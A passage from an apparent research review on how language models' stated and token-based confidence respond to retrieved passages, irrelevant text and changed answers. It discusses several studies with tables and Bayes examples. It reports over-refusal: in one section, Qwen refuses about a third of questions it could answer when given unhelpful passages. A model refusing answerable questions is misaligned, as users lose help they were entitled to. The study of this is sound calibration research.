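A study by Kumaran and colleagues, as summarized in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), suggests that a model computes its verbal confidence while generating the answer, stores it at positions next to the answer and retrieves it when asked. The stored information also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. If this is right, stated confidence depends on the answer to some extent, though a strong tendency toward high ratings could still make the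 differences between answers small.

Seo and colleagues go further and call independence from the answer a primary cause of overconfidence. But independence alone doesn't imply overconfidence. The simulated score based on difficulty was independent of the answer and almost perfectly calibrated. Something else must also make the model's confidence too high. Their training remedy reduced overconfidence, but it taught the model to give wrong answers low ratings, so it may have lowered ratings in general as well as making them depend more on the answer.

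### Replacing the model's wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) changed a model's answer and looked for the parts of the model that produced the change in confidence. They worked mainly with two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one in the conversation, kept everything else the same and asked for the rating again.

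They measured the model's preference for high ratings as the average logit of six high ratings, such as 90, minus the average logit of six low ones, such as 10. Logits are the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. Changes in this measure correlated strongly with changes in stated confidence, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama on PopQA.

Inserting the truth raised confidence in some cases and lowered it in others. To find the source of overconfidence, the researchers used only the cases in which confidence fell sharply. They then tested four replacements with Qwen on PopQA. In their example, the model was asked for Henry Feilden's occupation and wrongly answered "architect".

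| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings | Top ten components shared with the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Right answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

A fall of 8 means that the typical ratio of the probability of high ratings to that of low ratings became about 3,000 times smaller, so confidence depended heavily on which answer was in the conversation. But it fell about as much for the right answer as for a wrong one, and "board game", which isn't an occupation, had nearly the same effect as "politician". Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true".

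However, the researchers had selected cases in which inserting the right answer lowered confidence, so a large average fall was to be expected, and the table can't show how models respond to right answers in general. The comparison between replacements is more informative if the averages come from the same cases, but it covers only one 3-billion-parameter model on one dataset.

The average fall from inserting the right answer also depended on the wording of the confidence question. It ranged from 3.35 to 10.63 across four versions, one of which was "How certain are you that it is correct?" The differences between the four replacements were much smaller.

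Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each connection inside a model contributed to the preference for high ratings. The most important components were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, they were mostly MLP blocks (which process each token position separately), especially those in layers 30, 35 and 26. In Llama, the most important component was a layer 14 attention head, which carries information between positions. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other datasets.

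The researchers then disabled the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total. This removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings in both models on PopQA and Natural Questions. Weakening the output of the top ten components also reduced overconfidence across whole datasets, including questions outside the selected cases. This is good evidence that these components help cause high ratings and aren't just active when ratings are high.

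The components overlapped little with those that produced the answer itself. For Qwen on PopQA, only about three of the top ten were the same. Different components were also involved when inserting the truth raised confidence, with none of the top ten in common. The models may therefore have some mechanism that responds to right answers, but the main experiment wasn't designed to measure how often it prevails.

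These results contradict the strongest form of the claim that stated confidence is independent of the answer, because changing the answer could remove most of the preference for high ratings in the selected cases. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that confidence depends much more on whether the model would have given the answer than on whether the answer is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* is also consistent with this claim. It reports higher total confidence across the four options when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own (198% to 315%) than when it presented the answer as the user's (135% to 243%). But this difference in attribution can't explain the drop in preference for high ratings that Zhao and colleagues found, because their replacement answers still appeared in the conversation as the model's own.

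## The view that retrieved evidence makes confidence more accurate

A confidence score that doesn't depend on the answer can still change with evidence, as P(IK) did when the rodeo article came before the question. The most favorable view of retrieval is that these changes follow the content of the passages, so good passages make confidence more accurate. Testing this view requires a standard for how much confidence should change.

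### What a rational change would be

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.40 in an answer, and a search then returns a passage. The passage may support the answer, support a rival answer or be irrelevant. If the answer is right, these results have probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. If it is wrong, they have probabilities of 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15. With $R$ for "the answer is right", $W$ for "it is wrong" and $E$ for the search result, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence:

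$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(R)\,P(E \mid R)}{P(R)\,P(E \mid R) + P(W)\,P(E \mid W)}$$

| Passage | Right answer and this passage | Wrong answer and this passage | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.38 = 0.84 |
| Supports a rival | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.47 = 0.04 |
| Irrelevant | 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06 | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40 |

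The supporting passage raises confidence because it is eight times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong. The irrelevant passage leaves confidence unchanged because it is equally likely either way. *NOVA* (2026), a method for calibrating verbalized confidence in RAG systems, sorts passages similarly, but it separates those that are on topic without answering the question from those unrelated to the question.

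The three results have probabilities of 0.38, 0.47 and 0.15, so the average new confidence is 0.40, the same as before. Whatever the probabilities are, evidence can't raise a rational model's expected confidence in a particular answer, so a study that finds only that retrieval raised confidence hasn't shown that confidence improved. Average confidence in the model's final answer can rise, however, because the model can switch to the rival answer when the passage supports it.

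### Better-informed confidence and higher accuracy

In a hypothetical set of many questions like this one, the model keeps its answers after the search, and 40% of them are right. Before the search, every answer has a confidence of 0.40, so the ECE is 0, but the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The search makes confidence better informed without changing the ECE or accuracy, with most right answers now scoring 0.84 and most wrong ones 0.04.

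Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.90 in every answer, and is right 45% of the time without retrieved passages and 90% of the time with them. Adding the passages lowers its ECE from 0.45 to 0 without changing its confidence.

| Case | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence becomes better informed | 0 → 0 | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.90 |
| Accuracy rises to meet confidence | 0.45 → 0 | 0.45 → 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

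Both changes help a user, but the second lasts only while the search keeps finding the answer. When the search fails, the model's stated confidence will still be 0.90. ECE reflects only the second change, and the Brier score reflects both without separating them. Jiang and colleagues found lower ECE on MC-test with added evidence, but accuracy fell there, so rising accuracy can't explain the lower ECE.

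### Estimates made before answering

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on questions without source material, so any sensible response to such material had to come from generalization. They tested this response more widely on TriviaQA, whose questions come with relevant Wikipedia articles. Adding the article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the model could find the relevant fact more easily.

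They also added hints to grade-school math problems. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of a correct solution. It was lower with hints that led to a wrong answer than with correct hints, though the wrong hints partly misled the model. Hints written for a different problem lowered P(IK). This drop may be reasonable, even though irrelevant text left confidence unchanged in the Bayes example, because P(IK) estimates whether the model will answer correctly and a distracting hint can make a correct answer less likely.

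This early evidence shows that P(IK) moved in the right direction, but not whether it moved by the right amount, because the researchers didn't report how often the model was right when it had the articles. Its 78% estimate for the rodeo question would be too low if it could answer 95% of similar questions with the article, and too high if it could answer 60%.

### One helpful passage among ten

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, controlled how many of the retrieved passages contained the answer. They tested models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones. The unhelpful passages were hard to dismiss because the researchers searched for text that resembled the question in wording and meaning.

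They compared nine confidence scores, most of which came from 16 sampled answers or from asking the model for a probability. The table shows Brier scores for three of them: agreement among samples, verbalized confidence given in the same turn as a single answer, and "similarity", which measures how alike the samples are.

| Model and score | No passages | 10 unhelpful | 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful | 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful |
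|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Llama, verbalized | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Llama, similarity | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.292 | 0.275 | 0.262 |
| Qwen, agreement | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.150 | 0.075 |
| Qwen, verbalized | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.242 | 0.124 |
| Qwen, similarity | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.297 | 0.268 | 0.283 |

One helpful passage among ten cut the error of the agreement score by about 80% for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Adding ten more unhelpful passages made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are sensitive to whether the needed knowledge is available. These results are some of the best evidence that retrieval makes confidence more accurate.

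They also report that calibration got worse when none of the passages helped. This is true of the agreement score, especially for Llama, but Llama's verbalized confidence had a much lower error with ten unhelpful passages than with no passages. The similarity scores got worse when a helpful passage was present, perhaps because they aren't on a probability scale. Qwen did worse with five helpful passages than with one, and it is unclear why.

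The Brier score falls when accuracy rises, so these figures mix the two kinds of improvement. We can partly separate them for Qwen2.5 7B, because the paper also gives its accuracy on the questions it didn't refuse. If a model with accuracy $a$ gives every answer the same confidence, its best possible Brier score is $a(1-a)$. A lower score requires confidence that differs between right and wrong answers.

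| Passages | Accuracy | Best constant confidence | Agreement | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 0.242 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| 10 unhelpful | 16.8% | 0.140 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 86.3% | 0.118 | 0.078 | 0.119 |

Higher accuracy alone would produce most of the improvement in agreement's Brier score, since the best score from giving every answer the same confidence also falls by half. But agreement went from slightly worse than this constant to about a third better, so it probably also became a better guide to which answers are right. This comparison assumes that the accuracy figures apply to the answers behind the Brier scores. Agreement is based on the most common of 16 answers, which may be right more often than a single answer. If that raised accuracy to about 91.5%, agreement's advantage over the constant would disappear.

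Verbalized confidence could improve in this way even if the model never adjusted it in response to the evidence. A model that always stated 0.90 would score 0.48 without passages and 0.12 with one helpful passage, almost exactly what Qwen scored. But with ten unhelpful passages, that model would score 0.68, while Qwen scored 0.44. Qwen's stated confidence must therefore have fallen or become more selective, though not nearly enough to match its accuracy of 17%.

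With ten unhelpful passages, the agreement score worsened only from 0.250 to 0.261, but this small change also understates the problem. Accuracy had fallen so far that always reporting a confidence of 0.17 would have earned a better score, 0.14. Zhou and colleagues' calibration charts for this condition show strong overconfidence, even on questions that the model reliably answered correctly without passages.

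### Refusing questions the model could answer

These Brier scores leave out refusals, which became common when no passage helped. Zhou and colleagues first sampled answers without passages to find out which questions each model could answer, then counted refusals of those questions as over-refusals.

Without passages, Qwen correctly answered 78% of the questions it could answer and refused none. With ten unhelpful passages, it refused 35.5% and got 50% wrong, leaving only about 15% right. One helpful passage eliminated refusals.

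The refusals were also poorly targeted. Given ten unhelpful passages, Qwen refused 36.3% of all questions and 35.5% of those it could answer without the passages, which implies that it refused about 37% of those it couldn't. Its refusals therefore depended on whether the passages held the answer, and hardly at all on whether Qwen could answer without them. In the Bayes example, an irrelevant passage should not change a confident answer.

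The researchers then tried training Qwen to refuse more appropriately. One method, R-tuning, taught it to reply "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. This raised over-refusal with ten unhelpful passages from 35.5% to 67.8%. Another method put unhelpful passages in the training prompts and taught Qwen to give the right answer if it knew it and refuse if it didn't. Over-refusal fell to 27.0%, and the share of questions that Qwen either answered correctly or properly refused rose from 29.0% to 62.0%. But when one passage did contain the answer, the model trained this way refused 23% of questions, while the original refused none.

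A procedure that first estimates whether the model can answer correctly without the passages, and then decides whether to use them, worked better. With ten unhelpful passages, it reduced the untrained model's over-refusal rate to 28.2%, compared with 77.0% for simply rejecting low-confidence answers. The model apparently still had much of the knowledge it needed, but the passages kept it from using that knowledge.

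### Supporting and unrelated documents in medical questions

Multiple-choice questions let researchers measure confidence more directly, because each option has a probability. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 2,206 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a medical dataset. They used the probability of the top option as the model's confidence. For the supporting document, they used the dataset's explanation of the right answer, and they took the unrelated documents from other questions.

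The table gives accuracy and average confidence, in percent, when the documents come before the question. The confidence averages combine the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers, weighted by accuracy.

| Model | No document: accuracy / confidence | Supporting document: accuracy / confidence | Three unrelated documents: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 49 / 61 | 89 / 81 | 47 / 59 |
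| Qwen2.5 72B | 60 / 63 | 90 / 81 | 46 / 66 |
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 52 / 57 | 86 / 96 | 52 / 85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38 / 40 | 73 / 50 | 32 / 39 |
| Meditron 70B | 36 / 41 | 68 / 50 | 36 / 44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59 / 39 | 21 / 32 | 21 / 33 |

Qwen2.5 14B came closest to the rational pattern. Its confidence rose by 20 points with a supporting document and hardly changed with unrelated ones. The supporting document also widened the gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers. Average confidence in right answers rose from 0.67 to 0.84, while confidence in wrong ones stayed at about 0.55. Calibration error fell only from 12.1 to 8.6 points, because the model went from overconfident to underconfident.

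Adding unrelated documents changed the larger Qwen model's confidence little, but its accuracy fell by 15 points and its calibration error rose from 4.0 to 20.4 points. Confidence should stay steady if the answer stays the same, but here the documents led the model to choose worse answers.

Ozaki and colleagues say that both Phi and Qwen can tell whether a document is relevant to the answer, but Phi's figures support this only weakly. Three unrelated documents raised Phi's confidence from 57% to 85% without changing its accuracy. That increase was nearly three quarters as large as the one a supporting document produced. Phi's calibration error rose from 5.6 to 33.7 points.

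Llama 2 and Meditron, a Llama 2 model with further medical training, were more confident when given supporting documents than when given unrelated ones. But the right document raised their accuracy by more than 30 points and their confidence by only about 10. As a result, Llama 2's calibration error rose from 2.2 to 22.4 points, even though the evidence nearly doubled its accuracy.

Llama 3.1 70B scored 21% whether or not the document was relevant, below the 25% expected from guessing. It may have chosen the same letter for almost every question, so this looks more like a problem with the prompt format than a response to evidence. The three models not in the table gained little or no accuracy from the supporting document.

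The position of a document also mattered, even though it doesn't change the evidence the document provides. Moving the supporting document from before the question to after the options lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 89% to 79% and its confidence in right answers from 0.84 to 0.77. Meditron was more sensitive to position. With one supporting and two unrelated documents, its accuracy was 54% when they came first and 34% when they came last, slightly lower than with no documents. The paper recommends the last position for reducing entropy, but its own figures for the two Qwen models and Phi show lower entropy with a supporting document in the earlier positions.

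The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 yes-no-maybe questions from PubMedQA. Putting a supporting document before the question cut Qwen2.5 14B's calibration error from 15.9 to 4.7 points, while unrelated documents raised it to 18.4. The option probabilities reported for this dataset are unusable, because every figure for the tests with documents is identical to the one for MedMCQA. Some of the entropies are 1.38, which is impossible with three options, where the maximum is $\ln 3$, about 1.10.

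These documents made the task easier than ordinary retrieval. A search rarely returns an explanation written for the exact question asked, and text about a different medical question is easier to recognize as useless than the closely related but unhelpful text in Zhou and colleagues' study. This may be one reason why unhelpful text barely affected Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy in this study but cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's accuracy by more than half in Zhou and colleagues' study.

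### When the confidence belongs to experts

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a much larger benefit from search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7% on the paper's main test without search and 89.3% with it. Longer reasoning didn't help in the same way. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash peaked at 45.0% with a short reasoning budget and fell to 35.7% with a somewhat longer one.

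However, this test measures how well the model predicts experts' confidence, not how confident the model is in its own answers. The researchers took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the label and asked the model to predict it. A model can be certain, and right, that experts have low confidence in a claim. The 89.3% is therefore the model's accuracy in choosing among the four labels, and "overconfidence" in the paper means predicting stronger labels than the experts gave.

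The gain may have come from Gemini finding the original statements and copying their labels, rather than weighing evidence about the climate. The reports are public and print the label in parentheses after each statement, and Lacombe and colleagues don't mention excluding the reports from the search. To learn whether search made Gemini's own confidence more accurate, researchers would have to ask it how likely each predicted label was to be right and compare those estimates with how often the labels were right.

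## The view that added text raises confidence whatever it says

In Ozaki and colleagues' study, unrelated medical documents made Phi much more confident but no more accurate. Several other studies suggest that added text tends to make a model more confident even when the text is useless. A weaker claim is that confidence does not fall when the text contradicts the answer. The two claims need different evidence, because a confidence score that never changed would support the weaker claim and refute the stronger one.

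### Contradictions among a hundred passages

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) tested the weaker claim on Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering system built on a T5 model with 770 million parameters. The system searches Wikipedia for 100 short passages and reads them all before generating an answer. For questions it had answered correctly, the researchers replaced the answer in some of the passages with a random one of the same type. For example, they might change 1995 to 1936 in a passage about the Buffalo Bills' last division title.

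On average, about 17 of the 100 passages contained the answer on Natural Questions and about 22 on TriviaQA. The table shows the percentage of questions on which confidence fell after the researchers changed a given share of these passages. They measured confidence with a token score and a separate classifier trained to predict whether the system's answer was right.

| Share of answer passages changed | Natural Questions, token score | Natural Questions, classifier | TriviaQA, token score | TriviaQA, classifier |
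|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48 | 57 | 62 | 74 |
| 50% | 50 | 56 | 70 | 80 |
| 75% | 50 | 57 | 74 | 81 |
| 100% | 52 | 57 | 74 | 78 |

If the changes moved confidence up or down at random, confidence would fall on about half of the questions, as the token score did on Natural Questions. Chen and colleagues see no clear connection between confidence and the share of altered passages. That fits Natural Questions better than TriviaQA, where the token score fell more often as the share grew. The percentages don't show how far confidence fell.

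In the last row, every answer passage has the new answer, so the passages agree again and the row doesn't test contradictions among them. The figures presumably show the system's confidence in whatever answer it gave. The paper describes them as confidence in the correct answer, but that can hardly be right, because with all the passages changed, the system gave its original answer to only about 2% of Natural Questions items. Its confidence in that answer should therefore have fallen almost every time.

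The effect may also be small because the system made little use of most passages. When the researchers changed the answer in all but the three passages the model attended to most, it still gave the original answer to 69% of Natural Questions items. Contradictions in passages that have little influence on the answer may also have little influence on confidence.

### Uncertainty with the right document and an irrelevant one

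Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested the stronger claim by giving models irrelevant documents. They ran the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 chat and Mistral on 3,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. For every question, they sampled ten answers and computed seven measures of uncertainty, which go down as confidence goes up.

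Four of the measures use token probabilities. They are predictive entropy, semantic entropy and a version of each that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. The other three use only the similarity of the sampled answers. Predictive entropy is the average negative log probability of the samples $r_1, \dots, r_B$ given the input $x$:

$$\text{PE} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \ln P(r_b \mid x)$$

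The "eigenvalue" measure, one of the three based on similarity, is roughly the number of different meanings among the samples. It is 1 if all ten agree and 10 if they have nothing in common. These are the averages on PopQA:

| Model and measure | No document | Irrelevant document | Right document | Irrelevant document's fall as a share of the right one's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 | 19% |
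| Llama 2, eigenvalue | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 | 64% |
| Mistral, predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 57% |
| Mistral, eigenvalue | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 100% |

Irrelevant documents didn't improve accuracy, but they significantly lowered all seven uncertainty measures for both models. For Llama 2's predictive entropy, the document's content mattered much more than its presence. Converted back from logarithms, the typical probability of a sampled answer rose from 0.28 to 0.33 with an irrelevant document and to 0.71 with the right one. For Mistral's eigenvalue measure, content made no difference. Mistral's samples had about four meanings without a document and nearly always one with either kind of document.

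However, samples can agree without the model being confident in an answer. If Mistral responded all ten times that an irrelevant document didn't contain the answer, the eigenvalue measure would also be close to 1. Zhou and colleagues' Qwen model, which is about the same size, often refused to answer when no passage helped, so refusals could explain part of Mistral's drop.

When a model kept its answer to a PopQA question after reading an irrelevant document, its uncertainty stayed about the same or rose, so the drops in the table's averages must come from questions on which the answer changed. Irrelevant documents seem to have lowered uncertainty mainly by leading the model to a different answer, not by making it surer of its original one.

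### Four axioms

Soudani and colleagues set out axioms for how a model's uncertainty should change when it receives a passage. In their example, the question is what Manchester United's stadium is called, and the passage gives the right answer, Old Trafford.

| Axiom | Answer without the passage → with it |
|---|---|
| 1. If the answer stays the same and the passage supports it, uncertainty should fall | Old Trafford → Old Trafford |
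| 2. If the answer stays the same and the passage contradicts it, uncertainty should rise | Wembley → Wembley |
| 3. If the model drops an answer that the passage contradicts for one that it supports, uncertainty should fall | Wembley → Old Trafford |
| 4. If the model drops an answer that the passage supports for one that it contradicts, uncertainty should rise | Old Trafford → Wembley |

The axioms assume that the passage is trustworthy, factually correct and free of contradictions, which a real search can't guarantee. Axioms 3 and 4 also assume that any wrong answer should have higher uncertainty than any right one. Only a score with an AUROC of 1 achieves this, and even a well-calibrated score often won't, so the axioms are more reasonable as claims about averages than about single questions.

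The next table shows results for Llama 2 on PopQA with passages from Contriever, a search system that matches questions and passages by meaning. Each percentage is the share of questions on which uncertainty changed as the axiom requires.

| Axiom | Required change | Predictive entropy | Share | Eigenvalue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fall | 0.74 → 0.41 | 66% | 2.03 → 1.14 | 55% |
| 2 | Rise | 0.82 → 0.59 | 42% | 2.09 → 1.27 | 7% |
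| 3 | Fall | 1.42 → 0.30 | 88% | 4.73 → 1.11 | 93% |
| 4 | Rise | 1.01 → 0.56 | 38% | 2.56 → 1.41 | 21% |

Average uncertainty fell in all four cases, so it met axioms 1 and 3 and failed axioms 2 and 4. For axioms 2 and 4, the falls were statistically significant for the eigenvalue measure but not for predictive entropy. Results for the other measures, Mistral and the other datasets were broadly similar. This pattern would appear if uncertainty generally tended to fall whenever a passage was present, and axioms 1 and 3 would then be poor tests of whether uncertainty responds to evidence.

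However, uncertainty fell less when the final answer was wrong. With passages, predictive entropy averaged 0.30 to 0.41 in the two cases that end in a right answer and 0.56 to 0.59 in the two that end in a wrong one. Someone who sees only answers given with retrieval could still use predictive entropy to tell some right answers from wrong ones, though not reliably, since its AUROC was 0.62. The axioms compare uncertainty with and without passages, so they don't measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

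The evidence for axioms 2 and 4 is also thin. Judging by the percentages, only 73 of the 3,000 questions fit axiom 2 and 131 fit axiom 4. Nearly two thirds of the questions fit none of the four axioms, presumably because the model usually went from one wrong answer to another, which the axioms don't cover. When the researchers supplied the right document themselves, apparently only seven questions fit axiom 2.

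In the main test, the researchers also did not check what the passages said. They counted a passage as supporting the model's answer if the answer was right and as contradicting it if the answer was wrong, even if the search had found nothing useful. In a second test, they used a classifier to compare each answer with the passage, but they counted neutral passages as supporting the answer. The results were much the same.

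Two exceptions on TriviaQA show that uncertainty doesn't always fall. With passages retrieved by Contriever, Mistral's predictive entropy rose from 0.83 to 1.14 when it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, as axiom 4 requires. In the second test, Llama 2's predictive entropy rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.88, when it kept an answer that the passage supported, although axiom 1 requires a fall.

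### Adding noise to the right passage

*NOVA* studies the verbalized confidence of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Each model received three passages retrieved from Wikipedia, reasoned step by step, and gave an answer and its confidence in that answer.

Average ECE over four datasets ranged from 0.409 to 0.583, depending on the model and the search method. It was much lower on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA (0.17 to 0.27) than on Bamboogle, a small set of questions that require combining facts (0.57 to 0.76). Confidence was poorly calibrated with retrieval, but we can't tell whether retrieval was the cause, because the results include no comparison without passages.

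A controlled test on two of the models comes closer to identifying a cause. The researchers gave each model a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two extra passages written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra passages contradicted the right answer, covered the topic without answering the question, or were unrelated to the topic. The table gives averages over the four datasets, and the ranges show the effect of placing the right passage first, second or third.

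| Passages | ECE, Llama 3.1 | AUROC, Llama 3.1 | ECE, distilled Llama | AUROC, distilled Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Plus two contradictory | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 | 0.462–0.509 | 0.479–0.505 |
| Plus two on the topic | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 | 0.127–0.137 | 0.585–0.607 |
| Plus two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 | 0.116–0.124 | 0.595–0.618 |

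Contradictory passages raised ECE by far the most. *NOVA* reports increases of 31.6% for Llama 3.1 and 35.1% for the distilled model on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. These are evidently percentage points, since ECE went from roughly 0.1 to above 0.4. Average confidence stayed about level, so accuracy must have fallen by roughly 33 percentage points. The added text led the models to wrong answers, and they were as confident in those as they had been in the right ones.

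In one case, the question was about the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons*, and the three passages named three different planets. Llama 3.1 noted the conflict, chose one of the wrong planets and stated a confidence of 80%.

Irrelevant passages are a better test of the stronger claim, and the paper does report higher average confidence with them. The rise was probably small, because if a model is overconfident throughout and irrelevant text doesn't make it more accurate, its confidence can't rise by more than its ECE does. ECE rose by about 7 points for Llama 3.1 and by 1 or 2 for the distilled model. The smaller rise is below the 3.5-point margin of error that the paper gives for a dataset of 800 questions. AUROC fell by more than that margin in both models, so the extra text seems to have made confidence less informative as well as somewhat higher.

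Llama 3.1 also answered questions with no right passage. With only contradictory passages, its average ECE was 0.777, so it must have stated high confidence in many wrong answers. With only irrelevant passages, its average ECE was 0.273, well below the 0.41 to 0.42 it had with real search results. On Bamboogle, its AUROC with only irrelevant passages was 0.851, so it usually stated lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. This is evidence against the view that any added text is enough to make the model confident.

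Models also express confidence through how much they hedge. *BLUFF-1000* (2025) tested seven models with conflicting evidence, as a stand-in for poor search results, and found signs that they often fail to hedge more when the evidence gets worse. The paper calls its observations "not definitive", and they are relevant only to the weaker claim, because failing to hedge more isn't the same as becoming more confident.

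### The same reasoning after unrelated text

In all of these experiments, the added text could change the answer as well as the confidence. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, prevented this by holding the model's reasoning fixed. They gave Qwen3-32B mathematics problems from the MATH-500 collection and removed the last 64 tokens of the reasoning it wrote. They then asked the model to rate its confidence in the partial solution on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain".

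They repeated the request with the same problem and reasoning, but placed an excerpt from Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before the problem. They did this both for reasoning the model had written without extra text and for reasoning it had written after a long excerpt. The table shows how often the model chose "almost certain".

| Reasoning written | No extra text | 128 extra tokens | 16,000 extra tokens |
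|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra text | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| After a long excerpt | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

This is the clearest evidence that added text can itself raise confidence, because Shakespeare is irrelevant to a mathematics problem and the reasoning was identical. The excerpt also reduced the effect of the reasoning on the rating. The difference in how often the two sets of reasoning got the top rating fell from 21 percentage points without extra text to 5 with 16,000 extra tokens.

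The increase in confidence is smaller than it looks. Qwen typically chose between the top two ratings, meaning 80–90% and 90–100% confidence. If we take the midpoint of each range, the increase in the share of top ratings from 62.0% to 90.4% adds only about 3 points to average confidence. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model usually chose 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, a statistically significant increase that changed average confidence by much less than one point.

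Even so, the model behaved very differently with the extra text. When the researchers let it continue its reasoning instead of asking it for a rating, it finished within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without extra text and in 46% with 16,000 extra tokens. It also used "wait" and "maybe" less than half as often, which suggests that it checked its work less.

Rodionov and colleagues found that added text can also lower accuracy on harder problems. On a set of Olympiad-level questions, a long Shakespeare excerpt shortened the reasoning of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 43% and lowered its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. Mathematical lemmas and proofs had almost the same effect. They didn't measure confidence in that comparison, and their confidence tests used one model and no retrieval, so the size of the effect on confidence in a RAG system is unknown.

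### Possible causes

Copying is one explanation for the results with retrieved documents. Fusion-in-Decoder copied its answer word for word from the passages on 97% of Natural Questions items, and on 83% of the items where no passage contained the right answer. A model that copies a name from a document will tend to give that name in every sample, which would lower all seven of Soudani and colleagues' uncertainty measures whether or not the name is right. Copying would also explain why irrelevant documents lowered uncertainty only when the response changed.

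Copying can't explain the Shakespeare results, since the plays contained no answer to copy. The length of the prompt may matter here, because 16,000 tokens had a much larger effect than 128. Rodionov and colleagues suggest that a model's habits of checking its work and estimating its confidence don't carry over well to prompts unlike those in its training. They don't identify a mechanism inside the model, and they note that the cause could also be a general weakness with long inputs.

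Neither explanation implies that every model becomes more confident with any text. In Ozaki and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 14B, unlike Phi, was about as confident with unrelated documents as without them. Content can also matter a great deal, since Llama 2's predictive entropy differed greatly between right and irrelevant documents.

If a model is more confident with a document than without one, the cause could be the document's content, its length, or a change in the model's answer. A cleaner test would keep the answer and the length fixed. Researchers could ask a model for its confidence in "Old Trafford" after each of three equally long passages, one naming Old Trafford, one naming Wembley, and one about something else, and then do the same for "Wembley". If added text raises confidence whatever it says, each of the six scores should be higher than the score for the same answer without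 a passage.

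## Whether the disagreement about answers comes from how confidence is measured

The confidence a researcher measures for an answer depends on the procedure, although a test like the one with Old Trafford and Wembley assumes that a model has a single confidence in each answer. This may explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found that confidence matches accuracy once answers are grouped by meaning, while Xia and colleagues found that most scores hardly change when the meaning does. Both findings could be right if the researchers measured different things.

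### One answer in three contexts

Studies also disagree about whether verbalized confidence or token scores are better calibrated. Kim and Kang suspected that the result depended on the text that came before the answer when researchers computed its token score.

They tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU, without showing any answer options. This gave 20 combinations of model and dataset, each with 734 to 1,155 answers. One prompt asked for the model's best guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers kept the guess, the stated probability and the verdict on whether the guess was right. They then computed the token score of that same guess after three different inputs. If the guess is "Idaho", the inputs are:

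| Context | User's message | Start of the model's reply, before "Idaho" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013? Answer: | Nothing |
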